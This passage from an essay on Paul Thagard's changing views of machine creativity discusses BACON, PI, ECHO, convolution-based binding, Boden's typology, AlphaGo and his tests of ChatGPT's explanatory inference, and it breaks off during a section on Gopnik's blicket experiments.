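# Paul Thagard on whether AI can be creative or make scientific discoveries

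## Thagard's changing judgment of machine creativity

Paul Thagard is a Canadian philosopher of science and cognitive scientist who has built computer models of human thinking, especially scientific thinking, since the 1980s. His work bears on whether artificial intelligence (AI) can be creative, in the sense of producing ideas that are both new and valuable, and so perhaps make scientific discoveries. His answer has changed a good deal. In 1987 he welcomed programs that rediscovered known scientific laws. In 2021 he rated the leading AI systems well below people and expected the gap to last for centuries. By January 2026 he had withdrawn that forecast and credited OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, with creative hypotheses.

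Thagard came to the subject from philosophy. His online curriculum vitae (Thagard, 2025) lists a doctorate from Toronto in 1977, with a thesis on explanation and scientific inference, and a master's degree in computer science from Michigan in 1985. That year he and the psychologist Keith Holyoak presented a paper at an AI conference on the discovery of the wave theory of sound. *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992) is about episodes in which scientists replace one whole system of concepts with another. *The Cognitive Science of Science* (2012) covers explanation, discovery and conceptual change. Thagard was professor of philosophy at the University of Waterloo in Ontario from 1992 until 2016, and directed its cognitive science program for nearly two decades.

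Thagard looks for a theory of discovery that describes a mechanism, meaning parts whose interactions produce the result. The parts are mostly representations. In *AI Boom or Doom?*, a public draft of the opening chapters of his next book, Thagard (2026) defines a representation as "a structure or process that stands for something". An exit sign stands for a way out, a pattern of firing in a group of neurons can stand for a face, and the 0s and 1s of a computer's transistors form larger structures that stand for words or pictures. Since the definition covers both brains and computers, it leaves open whether a machine could have what discovery requires.

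The same draft defines creativity as what yields things that are novel, surprising and valuable. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden uses the same conditions in *AI Artificial Imagination*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, and holds that AI techniques can model the processes behind creative ideas. A random string of letters is new but worthless, and a correct sum is useful but surprises nobody, so neither counts as creative. Surprise also requires someone to be surprised, and value requires a purpose, so any rating of creativity includes a judgment about the audience.

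Thagard calls ChatGPT and its rivals "generative AI" because they can produce outputs that were absent from their training data. They therefore meet the condition of novelty almost by definition, though in a weak sense, since a reshuffled sentence would qualify. It takes an argument to show that they meet the other two conditions for creativity.

Thagard has long studied both how people form explanatory hypotheses and how they evaluate them, and he held a Canadian research grant for this work from 1992 to 1995. A later chapter of the new book tests ChatGPT on both abilities. A doctor forms a hypothesis by thinking of a rare infection, and evaluates it by deciding whether it explains the fever better than influenza does. A machine might be good at only one of these. It could generate thousands of candidate explanations without being able to tell which deserve a test, or rank theories expertly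 without ever having thought of one.

### Programs that rediscovered laws

Thagard gave an early judgment of machine creativity in *Computerized Creativity*, a short 1987 review in *The Scientist* of the book *Scientific Discovery*, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. The review starts from the complaint, already common, that a computer may play chess or diagnose an illness but will never write a good play or discover the theory of relativity. Langley and his colleagues could answer with programs that had arrived at laws associated with Boyle, Ohm, Kepler, Coulomb and several others.

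The best known of them, the BACON programs, use a few rules of thumb to look for quantitative laws in tables of measurements. If two quantities rise together, the program tries their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. If some combination stays constant, it reports that as a law. Suppose the table lists each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the time it takes to orbit, P. These rise together, so the program forms D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. Now D/P falls while D²/P rises, so it multiplies these to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. If distance is measured in Earth's distances from the Sun and time in Earth years, D³/P² is 1 for the Earth. For Jupiter, D is 5.2 and P is 11.86, so D³/P² is 140.6/140.7, or very nearly 1.

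Thagard put "discover" in quotation marks when he described these results. His caution was fair, because people had chosen which quantities went into the table and the program had only rediscovered a centuries-old law. The result was valuable, but it could not have surprised astronomers.

When Thagard wrote in the review that there is "nothing mysterious about creativity", he was reporting the view of Langley and his colleagues, who regarded discovery as the same general kind of information processing as ordinary problem solving. His modelling work suggests that he agreed that creativity is not mysterious. He called the book exciting and said that it showed the fertility of a computational approach, but praising a way of studying discovery does not amount to calling the programs creative.

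### The report cards of 2021

By 2021 machines had become far more impressive, and Thagard (2021) used report cards in *Bots and Beasts* to compare them systematically with people and other animals. According to Penguin Random House's page for the book, the checklist covers twenty characteristics of human intelligence. The page gives AI assistants and driverless cars as examples of the machines. It also mentions IBM's Watson, the computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, along with octopuses that open jars and chimpanzees that plan ahead.

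The checklist covered both features and mechanisms. Features are things that an intelligent being does, such as solving problems, making decisions, learning and creating. Mechanisms are the internal processes that make those things possible, and Thagard recalls that the benchmarks for these included images, concepts, rules, analogies, emotions, language, intentional action and consciousness. *Policy Recommendations*, a text drawn from the last part of the 2021 book, gives his reason for wanting both. Thagard complains there that psychologists' fixation on IQ has tilted the idea of intelligence towards language and mathematics, and that their habit of looking for correlations has discouraged them from looking for what produces the abilities. A machine may do well on a test by means that will fail elsewhere, and a list of mechanisms is one way to catch this.

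Thagard gave low ratings to all the leading AI systems of the day. In the preface to *Bots and Beasts*, he wrote that AI still fell short of humans in consciousness, emotion and creativity. He gave animals more credit than machines for consciousness, since he traced it back to fish. He also thought people had an advantage over both machines and animals because they can learn how to learn.

Thagard concluded that filling the gaps in AI performance would probably take centuries rather than decades, in a passage that *Notes for Chapter 1* (Thagard, 2025) places on page 90 of the book. In the policy chapter, he saw no immediate prospect of artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, and told readers that fears of a robot apocalypse could wait. Yet he thought it was not too soon to look for ways of handicapping AI so that it could not usurp people,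 and one of his suggestions was to limit its creativity. That advice makes sense only if engineers could one day build creativity into machines and could choose to leave it out. The low marks of 2021 therefore reflected how far machines had progressed, rather than any claim that a machine could never create.

### "Never been so wrong so fast"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after the book came out. In the draft, dated January 7, 2026, Thagard recalls the low ratings and the forecast of centuries and adds, "I have never been so wrong so fast." He says the evaluation became "obsolete", so it may have been right about the machines of 2021, but he treats the forecast as simply wrong.

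The book is not out yet, and its title has changed. Thagard's curriculum vitae listed it as *Doom or boom?* in August 2025, and the draft is titled *AI Boom or Doom?* By February 2026, Thagard (2026) was calling it *Boom or Doom?* on his website, with MIT Press as the publisher. Penguin's *Boom or Doom?* (2027) listing gives a publication date of February 16, 2027, and a length of 318 pages. Some of the material first appeared on Hot Thought, his blog for *Psychology Today*. Passages quoted from the draft may read differently in print.

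Thagard changed his mind mostly because he used ChatGPT. It astonished him by answering difficult questions in good prose, often with insight, though it was sometimes wrong. It was also the first program he had seen that convincingly passed the Turing test, in which people try to tell from a conversation whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. A much better version followed within months, and models that work through a problem in steps arrived in 2024 and 2025. He now writes that ChatGPT produces better poetry and short stories than most people do, and that it is better at scientific reasoning than anyone without an advanced degree. He mentions extensive tests by other people, but much of the evidence in these chapters comes from his own sessions with the models. This evidence is enough to refute a forecast that such abilities were centuries away, but it gives weaker support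 for a fine-grained rating of the models.

Thagard presents one of those sessions as an example of errors, but it also shows something about creativity. He asked ChatGPT 4 to summarise his philosophy and describe how having a pet had affected it. The summary was good, but the model made up a dog and its influence on his thought. By the end of 2024, a later model, o1, answered that there was no published record of his owning a pet, then openly speculated about how one might have influenced him. The invented dog was new and no doubt surprising, but it wasn't useful. The later answer was also inventive but included a check on the invention, so it roughly combined having an idea with judging one.

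Thagard also explains, in terms of mechanisms, why the new systems succeeded where older ones had not. Engineers turn each word, or each piece of an image or sound, into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. A procedure called attention then scores how much each item in a sequence should count towards the interpretation of every other item. Training adjusts the strengths of billions of connections when the network's predictions are wrong. Thagard lists nine advantages of this design. Several concern speed and scale, but breadth probably matters most for the old report cards, because a model that learns from the web can address any topic, whereas earlier systems were limited to their own domains.

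This may be why Thagard's forecast failed so badly. He had pictured gaps that researchers would have to fill, and anyone looking at a list of twenty characteristics, each with decades of slow work behind it, could easily conclude that the job would take centuries. Then a single family of training methods narrowed many of the gaps at once. Thagard does not offer this explanation in the draft, but it fits what he says about the design.

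Thagard's retraction is less complete on creativity than the famous sentence suggests. He writes that it is hard to keep up an elevated view of human creativity when a bank of computers can do as well as most of us. He also imagines a critic who calls him gullible and says that ChatGPT has no clue about explanation, understanding, meaning, causality, common sense, world knowledge or creativity. He answers the other charges under separate headings, but he gives creativity no heading and comes closest to answering that charge in his discussion of causality.

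Thagard is responding to Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist who, with her colleagues, argues that models like ChatGPT are excellent imitators but cannot innovate as small children do. Their evidence was an older Google model's failure on a puzzle about which objects set off a machine. Thagard gave ChatGPT a disguised version, and it found the right answer at once. He concluded that he had no reason to think it "merely imitative rather than innovative". The result counts against Gopnik's evidence, but the puzzle has one correct answer, which children also find, and solving it shows causal inference more than creativity. His claim must therefore depend mainly on his other evidence, the hypotheses that ChatGPT formed in his later tests of explanatory inference.

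Thagard leaves some objections unanswered for the moment. Sceptics can say that the way engineers train these models rules out creativity, and that the models copy words and images from their training data, which is the central claim in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. The charge of copying challenges novelty, the condition generative AI seemed to meet most easily. Thagard lists "Is AI capable of real creativity and originality?" among the questions for his chapter on art. Comparing AI with "most people" is reasonable for limericks, but for scientific discovery the relevant comparison is with the best scientists. Thagard leaves open how long it will take machines to overtake them.

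Thagard has largely kept his 2021 framework. In the third chapter of the new book, he again examines machine intelligence first by its features and then by its mechanisms. The publisher's description on Penguin Random House's page for *Boom or Doom?* says that general intelligence and superintelligence are appraised on the same basis. He has not concluded that machines now think as people do, and in a heading in the final chapter he calls generative AI a poor model of human minds and brains. He still holds that current models lack emotions and consciousness, but he now denies that they need either to understand something. He also argues that knowledge doesn't require consciousness, since so much human knowledge operates outside awareness.

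Two of the three shortfalls Thagard named in 2021 remain, but the third, creativity, is now separate from them. Whether it can remain separate depends on what creativity requires. As Thagard presents it, the case against machine art is that art both comes from human emotions and produces them, while generative AI can only fake them. If a creator has to care how the work turns out, a machine's low rating for emotion also lowers its rating for creativity. But if creativity only requires combining representations in new ways and selecting the good results, a machine without feelings could still rate highly.

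## How new ideas are made by combining old ones

Thagard holds that creating something means joining representations that nobody had joined before, a view he calls the combinatorial conjecture. The psychologist Dean Simonton defends much the same thesis in *Scientific Creativity* (2019) and cites Einstein's remark about "combinatory play". Thagard has gone further than most by building models of this process. He built an early one with Keith Holyoak using if-then rules, and a later one with Terrence Stewart, a colleague at Waterloo, using simulated neurons.

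### PI and the sound wave

The BACON programs found laws, which summarise measurements. Theories usually go further and propose things that nobody can observe, such as sound waves, to explain several facts at once. In *Discovering the Wave Theory of Sound*, Thagard and Holyoak (1985) described a program called PI, for "processes of induction", that could produce a simple theory of this sort.

PI stores each concept as a set of rules. The concept SWAN, for instance, includes the rule that if something is a swan, it is white. Only a few concepts are active at a time, and PI considers only their rules. A concept becomes active when a rule or goal refers to it, and it fades if nothing uses it. PI therefore doesn't have to try every pair of concepts in its memory, which would soon become impractical, since 10,000 concepts make almost 50 million pairs.

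Thagard and Holyoak used PI to explain why sound reflects, as it does in an echo. The program starts with an arbitrary sound, x, that reflects. The concepts SOUND and REFLECTS are active at the start, and REFLECTS activates two rules, that water waves reflect and that rope waves reflect. These rules have the same conclusion and differ in only one condition, so PI generalises that all waves reflect. This new rule would explain the echo if x were a wave, so PI adopts the hypothesis that it is. Since x is now both a sound and a wave, PI infers that all sounds are waves and combines the two concepts into a new one, SOUND-WAVE.

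PI combines concepts by a method that Thagard had outlined in *Conceptual Combination and Scientific Discovery* (1984). It compares the expectations from the two concepts and stores a new concept only if those expectations clash. PI stores nothing for "red apple", but "striped apple" causes a clash because PI's apples are solid red by default. Stripes are essential to anything striped, so PI keeps the stripes. Feminists vary less in their politics than bank tellers do, so PI gives its concept of a feminist bank teller the politics of a feminist. For SOUND-WAVE, the clash is that sound spreads in all directions while water waves spread across a surface. PI gives priority to the more specific information about sound, so the new concept is of a wave that spreads spherically.

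A clash is a reasonable sign that a combination contains something new, but "striped apple" is hardly creative. *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations* (Thagard, 1997) places combinations on a range from the mundane, such as "blue car", to the highly creative, such as "sound wave", "bacterial infection" and "natural selection". The creative examples all help to explain something, which "striped apple" does not.

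PI's inference that all sounds are waves looks too easy. Because x was an arbitrary sound, anything PI established about x would hold for every sound, but PI had only hypothesized that x was a wave. Balls bounce off walls too, and PI also used rules about balls to arrive at the particle theory of sound, which the Greek philosopher Democritus had favoured. PI rejected that theory because particles cannot explain how sounds pass through each other with little interference. Combining ideas produced both the good theory and the bad one, so PI needed a separate step to choose between them.

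The simulation is a plausible guess at how the wave theory of sound was discovered. The Roman architect Vitruvius gave the first systematic account of the theory in about the first century AD, and he compared sound with water waves and mentioned the difference in how they spread. But Thagard and Holyoak acknowledge that nobody knows how he or his predecessors arrived at it. In another run, PI reached the idea of waves through music, stringed instruments and vibrations. Both runs depended on people supplying rules about the right things, which was also the weakness of BACON.

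### Joining patterns of firing

PI's concepts are verbal, but an inventor may start from a picture and a composer from a sound. In *The Aha! Experience* (2011), Thagard and Stewart proposed a way of combining ideas that was meant to work for all of these. They started from the premise that a group of neurons can encode a vector by firing at different rates. Images, words and feelings can then all be represented as vectors, and one mathematical operation can combine any of them.

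The operation is convolution. If the two vectors are a and b, the entry in position k of the result is

c_k = Σ a_j b_(k−j)

where the sum runs over every position j, and the positions wrap round, so that the one before the first is the last. Take a = (1, 2, 0) and b = (0, 1, 1), with positions numbered 0, 1 and 2. Then

c_0 = a_0b_0 + a_1b_2 + a_2b_1 = 0 + 2 + 0 = 2

c_1 = a_0b_1 + a_1b_0 + a_2b_2 = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1

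c_2 = a_0b_2 + a_1b_1 + a_2b_0 = 1 + 2 + 0 = 3

and the combination is (2, 1, 3).

Each entry in the result draws on the whole of both vectors, so this mixes them more thoroughly than placing one list beside the other. The result is also no longer than the originals, so it can be combined again. Dalhousie University's *Everyone has a creative process* (2013) calls this "recursive binding" in its account of Thagard's work. The mixing can also be reversed, since convolving (2, 1, 3) with (−½, ½, ½) gives (1, 2, 0) again. With the long vectors that such models use, the recovery is usually approximate, but often good enough to identify the original vector.

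Most new combinations are useless, so the brain needs a way to notice the good ones. Thagard and Stewart propose that it uses emotion. On their account, an emotion combines a judgment of how something affects one's goals with a perception of one's bodily state, such as a racing heart. Both are patterns of firing, so convolution can bind them together and then bind the resulting emotion to the new idea. The "Aha!" is the experience of an idea bound to excitement in this way. In *Creativity*, a chapter of his *Brain-Mind* (2019), Thagard still holds that the brain uses emotions to evaluate whether a new product serves the creator's goals.

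The simulations showed that the proposal is feasible, since networks of simulated neurons can perform convolution and the patterns they produce can be used in further processing, including emotional processing. This matters because a theory of creativity in the brain is worth little if neurons couldn't carry it out. But the simulations fall well short of showing that brains do work this way, and the model didn't make a discovery by searching a large memory for two ideas worth joining.

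De Pasquale and Poirier (2016), in *Convolution and modal representations in Thagard and Stewart's neural theory of creativity*, argued that the algebraic properties of convolution make it unsuitable for this role on its own. One problem is that convolving b with a gives the same result as convolving a with b, so a boathouse and a houseboat would have the same vector unless the model first marked which word plays which role. De Pasquale and Poirier proposed adding another way of combining and using semantic pointers, which are compressed patterns of firing that the brain can expand into fuller ones. Thagard's 2019 chapter also uses semantic pointers, but it still forms new ones by bindings based on convolution. Someone could accept this objection to convolution and still believe the combinatorial conjecture.

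### Two hundred discoveries and inventions

Thagard tested the conjecture in "Creative Combination of Representations", a chapter of *The Cognitive Science of Science* (2012). He took 100 scientific discoveries and 100 technological inventions from published lists of the greatest ones, which kept him from choosing only examples that fit the conjecture. For each case he looked for the representations that the discoverer or inventor had combined. He found them in all 200 cases, with no counterexamples.

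It is hard to see how a discovery could fail to count as a combination, because almost any idea that someone can put in a sentence joins at least two concepts. The best candidate for an exception would be a discovery made by pure luck. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, who was not looking for X-rays, noticed a screen glowing near a covered electrical tube. But once he supposed that the tube was giving off an unknown kind of ray, he had combined "ray" with "passes through the cover", and a coder could record a combination. Unless the coder decides beforehand what would count as a discovery without combination, a score of 200 out of 200 is close to guaranteed.

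The study also had no comparison group. A list of the 100 greatest scientific blunders would probably have scored just as high, since the particle theory of sound is as much a combination as the wave theory. The study is therefore more useful as a survey of the ingredients of great ideas than as a test. It makes it plausible that creativity requires combination, in a loose sense of the word, but it can't show which combinations are creative.

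Gabora (2011), in *How Creative Ideas Take Shape*, offers a rival theory to Thagard's. She holds that creative thought works on an amalgam of items that the situation calls up, which may be hard to separate, rather than on the separate, ready-made representations that his theory starts from. If she is right, anyone who looks back at a finished discovery and lists two distinct ingredients is describing a separation that the discoverer never experienced. Studying half-formed ideas would be a better way to decide between the two theories than coding finished ones.

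### Machines that combine without feeling

Generative AI seems to meet the conjecture's basic requirement. Thagard argues in the 2026 draft that ChatGPT's input vectors, internal states and outputs should all count as representations. A single connection strength, like a single synapse in the brain, represents nothing, but the trained network as a whole can represent things in the world.

The models also combine these vectors constantly, but with a different operation from the Aha! model's. The core of attention is a weighted sum. With equal weights, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) would give (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), whereas convolution gave (2, 1, 3). A real model transforms the vectors before adding them and passes the result through further layers, so the final mixture can be far more complicated than an average. Thagard considers generative AI a poor model of the brain, but it could still fit the conjecture,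 which is about what gets joined and doesn't require a particular method, and PI didn't use convolution either.

Selecting useful combinations is the harder part, because Thagard gives emotion an important role in human creativity and says that current AI models have none. A machine would need another way to select, and part of it may come from a stage of training he describes, in which people's feedback steers the model towards some kinds of response and away from others. This gives the model a rough substitute for human preferences, though it feels nothing. Users also do some of the selecting when they ask for ten titles and keep one. Both methods can preserve useful combinations, even though neither gives the machine a stake in the outcome.

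Consciousness looks less important on Thagard's account. He argues that knowledge can operate outside awareness. If so, two patterns could also be bound together without awareness. People rarely know where their hunches come from. The conscious part is the thrill when the idea arrives. If the thrill matters because it picks out good ideas, an unconscious process that picked them out equally well could replace it.

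Others think this account leaves out the most important part of creativity. In *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity*, De Jaegher (2025) argues that AI has a more basic problem than a lack of emotion or originality. She believes that true creativity comes from things mattering to the creator, and that nothing matters to AI because it is not alive and has no needs or wants. Training AI to imitate preferences would not satisfy her, because the preferences would still be someone else's.

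Much of this dispute depends on what the word "creative" describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it can apply to a person, a process or a product, and that most definitions focus on the product. Aru (2024) points out that a chatbot's haiku can meet the standard definition, which requires only originality and effectiveness. We must then either accept that AI is creative in much the way people are, or change the definition. De Jaegher's argument is about the creator, so it could be right without making the haiku any worse. Thagard's definition concerns the product, while his theory of creativity concerns the process, so he can consistently call a machine's output creative and say that the machine produced it differently from how people would.

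Thagard has most reason to hesitate about AI creativity in art. In the draft, he notes that critics may say AI fakes emotion, that its products are not art at all but only the results of training, and that they lack the spark found in Beethoven or Emily Dickinson. He describes these views to introduce a later chapter on art, and the list as a whole is not his verdict.

Thagard is friendlier to AI art when he speaks in his own voice. He has used ChatGPT and other models to make pictures far better than any he could make himself, and he has enjoyed songs that AI programs composed. He also suggests that philosophers should be ready to revise their idea of art in response to what machines can do. In the preface he recalls asking a model in 2023 for a poem about AI. He found the poem elegant, and was chilled by the lines in which humans wonder whether they are "the shepherds or the sheep".

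Audiences have sometimes reacted in the same way. Nautilus' *AI Art Is Human Art* (2026) mentions an AI rock band, The Velvet Sundown, that drew more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025, and a picture that Jason Allen made with AI, which won first place at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. These successes are evidence against the claim that machine-made work can't please or move people, but they don't settle whether the machine deserves the credit, especially for Allen's picture, which he helped produce.

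### Boden's three kinds and AlphaGo

Margaret Boden treats combination as only one of three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity means finding something new within an accepted style or way of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, as when a composer writes a new fugue that follows all the rules. Transformational creativity means changing the space itself, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. For instance, August Kekulé departed from chemists' habit of thinking in open chains when he proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring.

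Thagard could correctly reply that Kekulé combined "molecule" with "ring", but this doesn't address Boden's interest in how far the new idea changed the rules for having further ideas. The two accounts are compatible if Thagard's describes the concepts that make up an idea and Boden's describes how the idea relates to what people thought before. Boden's scheme has the advantage of distinguishing a clever metaphor from a new chemistry, which the notion of combination alone does not.

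AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a good test of both accounts. Go players try to surround territory by placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. The game has about 10^170 legal positions, so no program can examine them all. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, compared how AlphaGo handles this to how animals solve problems.

AlphaGo has two neural networks. One suggests promising moves. It first learned from 28.4 million positions in human games, until it could predict an expert's next move 56% of the time, and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The other network estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. During a match, AlphaGo uses both to guide simulated continuations, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, so the search can explore moves other than those favoured by its training.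 After many simulations, it plays the move it has examined most often.

Some of the results overturned what players believed. AlphaGo repeatedly played along the second line and did well, despite the proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat". It also broke off standard sequences of moves before professionals thought them complete. Before AlphaGo, many professionals had believed that after some 3,000 years of Go, people were getting close to perfect play.

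Halina takes her standard from research on animal insight, in which an animal solves a new problem all at once, without trial and error. Some ravens, faced with food on a long string, pull up a length, hold it down with a foot and repeat until the food arrives, and they may do this on the first trial. Researchers usually explain such feats by saying that the animal simulates its actions before performing them and understands general properties of objects that it can apply to an unfamiliar situation. AlphaGo's search resembles the simulation, since the program can try a move and reject it without playing it, but AlphaGo has no general understanding. For example, it can't successfully play Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who holds all four corners, though a human player can adjust to that rule in a moment.

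Halina concludes that AlphaGo is creative, though by a process unlike animal insight. She credits it with transformational creativity, the kind traditionally thought to be beyond AI, because it changed how people understand Go. She suggests that its narrowness may have helped, because it was less bound by the proverbs that make the game learnable but some moves hard to consider.

Halina's claim about transformation fits the effect of AlphaGo's play better than anything that happened inside the program. Boden defines a conceptual space as a way of thinking that some social group knows and values, and by that definition the space of Go did change. But much of the changing was done by players who studied AlphaGo's games and gave up their proverbs. The program itself kept to the same rules and board and found strong moves among those that had always been legal, which looks more like exploration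 than transformation.

Her case does show that a machine can select valuable novelties without emotion. AlphaGo selects moves by estimating the chance of winning, where Thagard and Stewart would have excitement make the selection, and its estimates are better than any human player's feelings. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could play millions of games and learn from every result. No such rules determine whether a new scientific hypothesis is right, so a machine that proposes one has to judge it by how well it explains the evidence.

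## How hypotheses are formed and judged, and how ChatGPT did

People judge explanations every day. For example, someone who sees Tim and Harry jogging together after a quarrel that ended their friendship may conclude that they have made up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could be wrong, since the two might be former business partners who still have money to discuss. Philosophers call this kind of inference abduction. Thagard prefers "explanatory inference", by which he means both creating hypotheses that would explain something and evaluating them.

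In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) call coming up with a plausible hypothesis weak abduction and inferring the best one strong abduction. Thagard's early program PI mainly formed hypotheses, including both a wave theory and a particle theory of sound. He built another program, ECHO, to judge between theories.

### Explanatory coherence and ECHO

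Thagard set out the theory behind ECHO in his 1989 article "Explanatory Coherence". A hypothesis coheres with the facts it explains, and each supports the other. When several hypotheses are needed to explain a fact, they also cohere with one another, but each link is weaker, so the theory favours simple explanations. Analogies also increase coherence, as when waves explain the behaviour of both water and sound. Contradictory claims undermine each other, and rival explanations of the same fact usually do too. Unlike hypotheses, reports of observations have some credibility of their own. Whether to accept a claim depends on how well it fits with all the others.

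So nobody can judge the claims one at a time, because each theory's standing depends on its rival's. ECHO handles this with a small network in which each claim has a unit whose value runs from −1 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance). A positive link joins a hypothesis to each fact it explains, and a negative link joins claims that conflict. Each fact also has a positive link to a special unit whose value stays at 1, which gives observations their initial advantage. The program repeatedly recalculates all the values together until they settle.

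If a_i is the current value of unit i, and w_ij is the weight of the link between units i and j, the input to unit j is

net_j = Σ w_ij a_i

and the next value of unit j is

a_j(1 − d) + net_j(1 − a_j) if net_j is positive

a_j(1 − d) + net_j(a_j + 1) otherwise.

Here d is the decay, which pulls a value back towards 0 when nothing supports it. The factor after net_j shrinks as the value nears its limit, which keeps the value within range.

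In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, whereas Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning things combined with oxygen. A simplified network for this dispute, much smaller than Thagard's own, includes only two facts, that things burn and that metals gain weight when they burn. Oxygen explains both facts. Phlogiston explains only the burning, since a metal that gives something off ought to get lighter. Each explanatory link is 0.04, the link between the rival theories is −0.06, the support for each fact is 0.05 and the decay is 0.05. All four claims start at 0.

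After one round the two facts have values of 0.05, and the theories are still at 0. In the second round oxygen gets 0.04 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.004, and phlogiston gets half as much. Both theories rise at first, but oxygen rises faster. Once oxygen's value is more than two-thirds that of the burning, phlogiston loses more from the conflict than it gains from the fact it explains, and its value starts to fall. The values settle at about 0.56 for the burning, 0.59 for the weight gain, 0.52 for oxygen and −0.15 for phlogiston. Oxygen wins because it also explains the weight gain. If neither theory did, they would tie at about 0.19.

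A later account of coherence by Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt makes it easier to see why oxygen wins. They described coherence as the problem of dividing claims into accepted and rejected so that the satisfied links have the greatest total weight. Accepting or rejecting both linked claims satisfies a positive link, and accepting only one satisfies a negative link. If we accept both facts, accepting oxygen alone satisfies links worth 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.14. Accepting both theories scores 0.12, accepting phlogiston alone scores 0.10, and rejecting both scores 0.

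ECHO's answer depends on the links, which a person has to supply. Some defenders of phlogiston proposed that it had negative weight, which would explain why metals get heavier when they lose it. That adds a link to the weight gain, but the explanation now needs two hypotheses, so the link from each has only half the usual strength. ECHO can calculate the effect of adding such a hypothesis but cannot generate the hypothesis itself. A program that could do both would come much closer to what Thagard means by explanatory inference.

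### What Thagard asked ChatGPT

Thagard (2024), in *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?*, proposed a set of benchmarks for creating and evaluating hypotheses and tried them on ChatGPT. He found that it did both in many domains. He reports that it was limited to words and pictures. People can also start from other senses, as a mechanic does on hearing a rattle or a cook on smelling gas. Springer published the paper as a book chapter in 2025, and it is the basis of the chapter on scientific thinking in his new book.

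Under Thagard's theory of representations, a hypothesis can be a picture. ChatGPT 4 made one of the paper's pictures, which shows a bicycle crashing into a Tesla and scratching it. An owner who found the scratch later might picture its cause in the same way. A model that makes pictures could therefore, in principle, produce a hypothesis in that form.

Thagard says in the 2026 draft that ChatGPT is excellent at picking the best of several competing theories, and that he has tried it in more than twenty domains. For example, it judged that human energy consumption explains global warming better than random fluctuation does. This judgment is correct, but a well-read person would repeat it without weighing the evidence. The range of domains is more impressive than any single judgment, because a program like ECHO needs someone to prepare a new network for each dispute.

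Thagard admits that he can't tell how ChatGPT reaches these verdicts. When he asked, it denied using his own theory of explanatory coherence. It also denied using Bayesian inference, which rates a hypothesis h in the light of evidence e by the rule

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

so that a hypothesis does well if it was plausible beforehand and made the evidence likely. ChatGPT then compared these two methods with its own so acutely that he was astonished. But its denial isn't strong evidence about its workings, since a model's description of itself is one more piece of generated text.

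In ECHO, anyone can see that phlogiston lost because it has no link to the weight gain. ChatGPT's verdict comes from enormously many interacting connection strengths, and Thagard calls its method more opaque than either alternative. His partial answer is that ChatGPT gives detailed reasons for preferring a theory, which we can assess ourselves. This lets us judge whether an argument is good, but it doesn't show that the argument produced the verdict. Thagard makes the same point about mathematics. ChatGPT can prove that there is no largest integer, but we cannot know that the proof is why it says so.

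Thagard suspects that training a language model builds up constraints like those in a coherence network. For example, if one document in the training data says that Toronto is the capital of Canada, the many others that say Ottawa will outweigh it. He presents this idea as a project for research. A more modest possibility is to have a language model propose the links in a coherence network, let people inspect them, and leave the judging to a program as transparent as ECHO. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) examines how well language models can build the network that a coherence calculation needs.

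Floridi and colleagues deny that language models perform abduction. In their view, the models produce text from learned associations, and it looks like abduction because the people who wrote the training texts were reasoning. A model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. They accept that models come close to people on tests that ask for the best explanation of a story, but say the models don't check their explanations against reality unless someone connects them to another system that can.

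This last point is weaker than it sounds as a reply to Thagard. ECHO has no contact with reality either, and it would accept astrology if someone entered the right links. By explanatory inference, Thagard means forming hypotheses and judging how well they explain the evidence, which does not include gathering more evidence. The objection that ChatGPT's reasoning is borrowed is more serious, because a model could have learned the accepted conclusion about global warming along with the standard arguments for it.

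### The falling apple

The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors had already made a related objection in a *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). They argued that machine learning describes and predicts but never explains. For example, "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds a cause and a claim about what would have happened without it, such as that the apple would not have fallen if there were no gravity.

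Thagard put Chomsky's example to ChatGPT 4. It answered that the apple would fall because of gravity, in accordance with Newton's laws. When Thagard asked what would have happened if the hand had stayed closed, it said the force from the hand would have balanced gravity. It also said the apple would not fall in a world without gravity, because nothing would pull it down. Thagard's son, an engineer, gave similar answers. Thagard concluded that ChatGPT's answers refuted the claim.

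ChatGPT's answer refutes the claim that such a program can't state causes or say what would have happened otherwise. Chomsky and his co-authors could still say that ChatGPT was repeating textbook physics. But then they would need another example to show the deficiency, since most people who explain why apples fall are also repeating textbook physics.

In the same essay, Chomsky and colleagues raise a harder challenge, about originality. They compare Aristotle's theory that apples fall because the earth is their natural place with Einstein's theory that mass bends space-time. Einstein's idea was much less probable, but it explains far more. They say that intelligence needs both "creative conjectures" and "creative criticism", which is close to Thagard's division between forming hypotheses and evaluating them. Thagard and Chomsky thus largely agree about what explanation requires, but disagree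 about whether ChatGPT can do it. Questions about a dropped apple test whether a model can use Newton's idea, but not whether it could have come up with Einstein's.

### Blickets, goobles and teapots

Alison Gopnik's objection comes from her work with children. In a 2000 experiment, she and David Sobel showed children a machine that responded to some objects and not others. The children had to work out which objects were "blickets", a made-up word for those that set off the machine, regardless of shape or colour.

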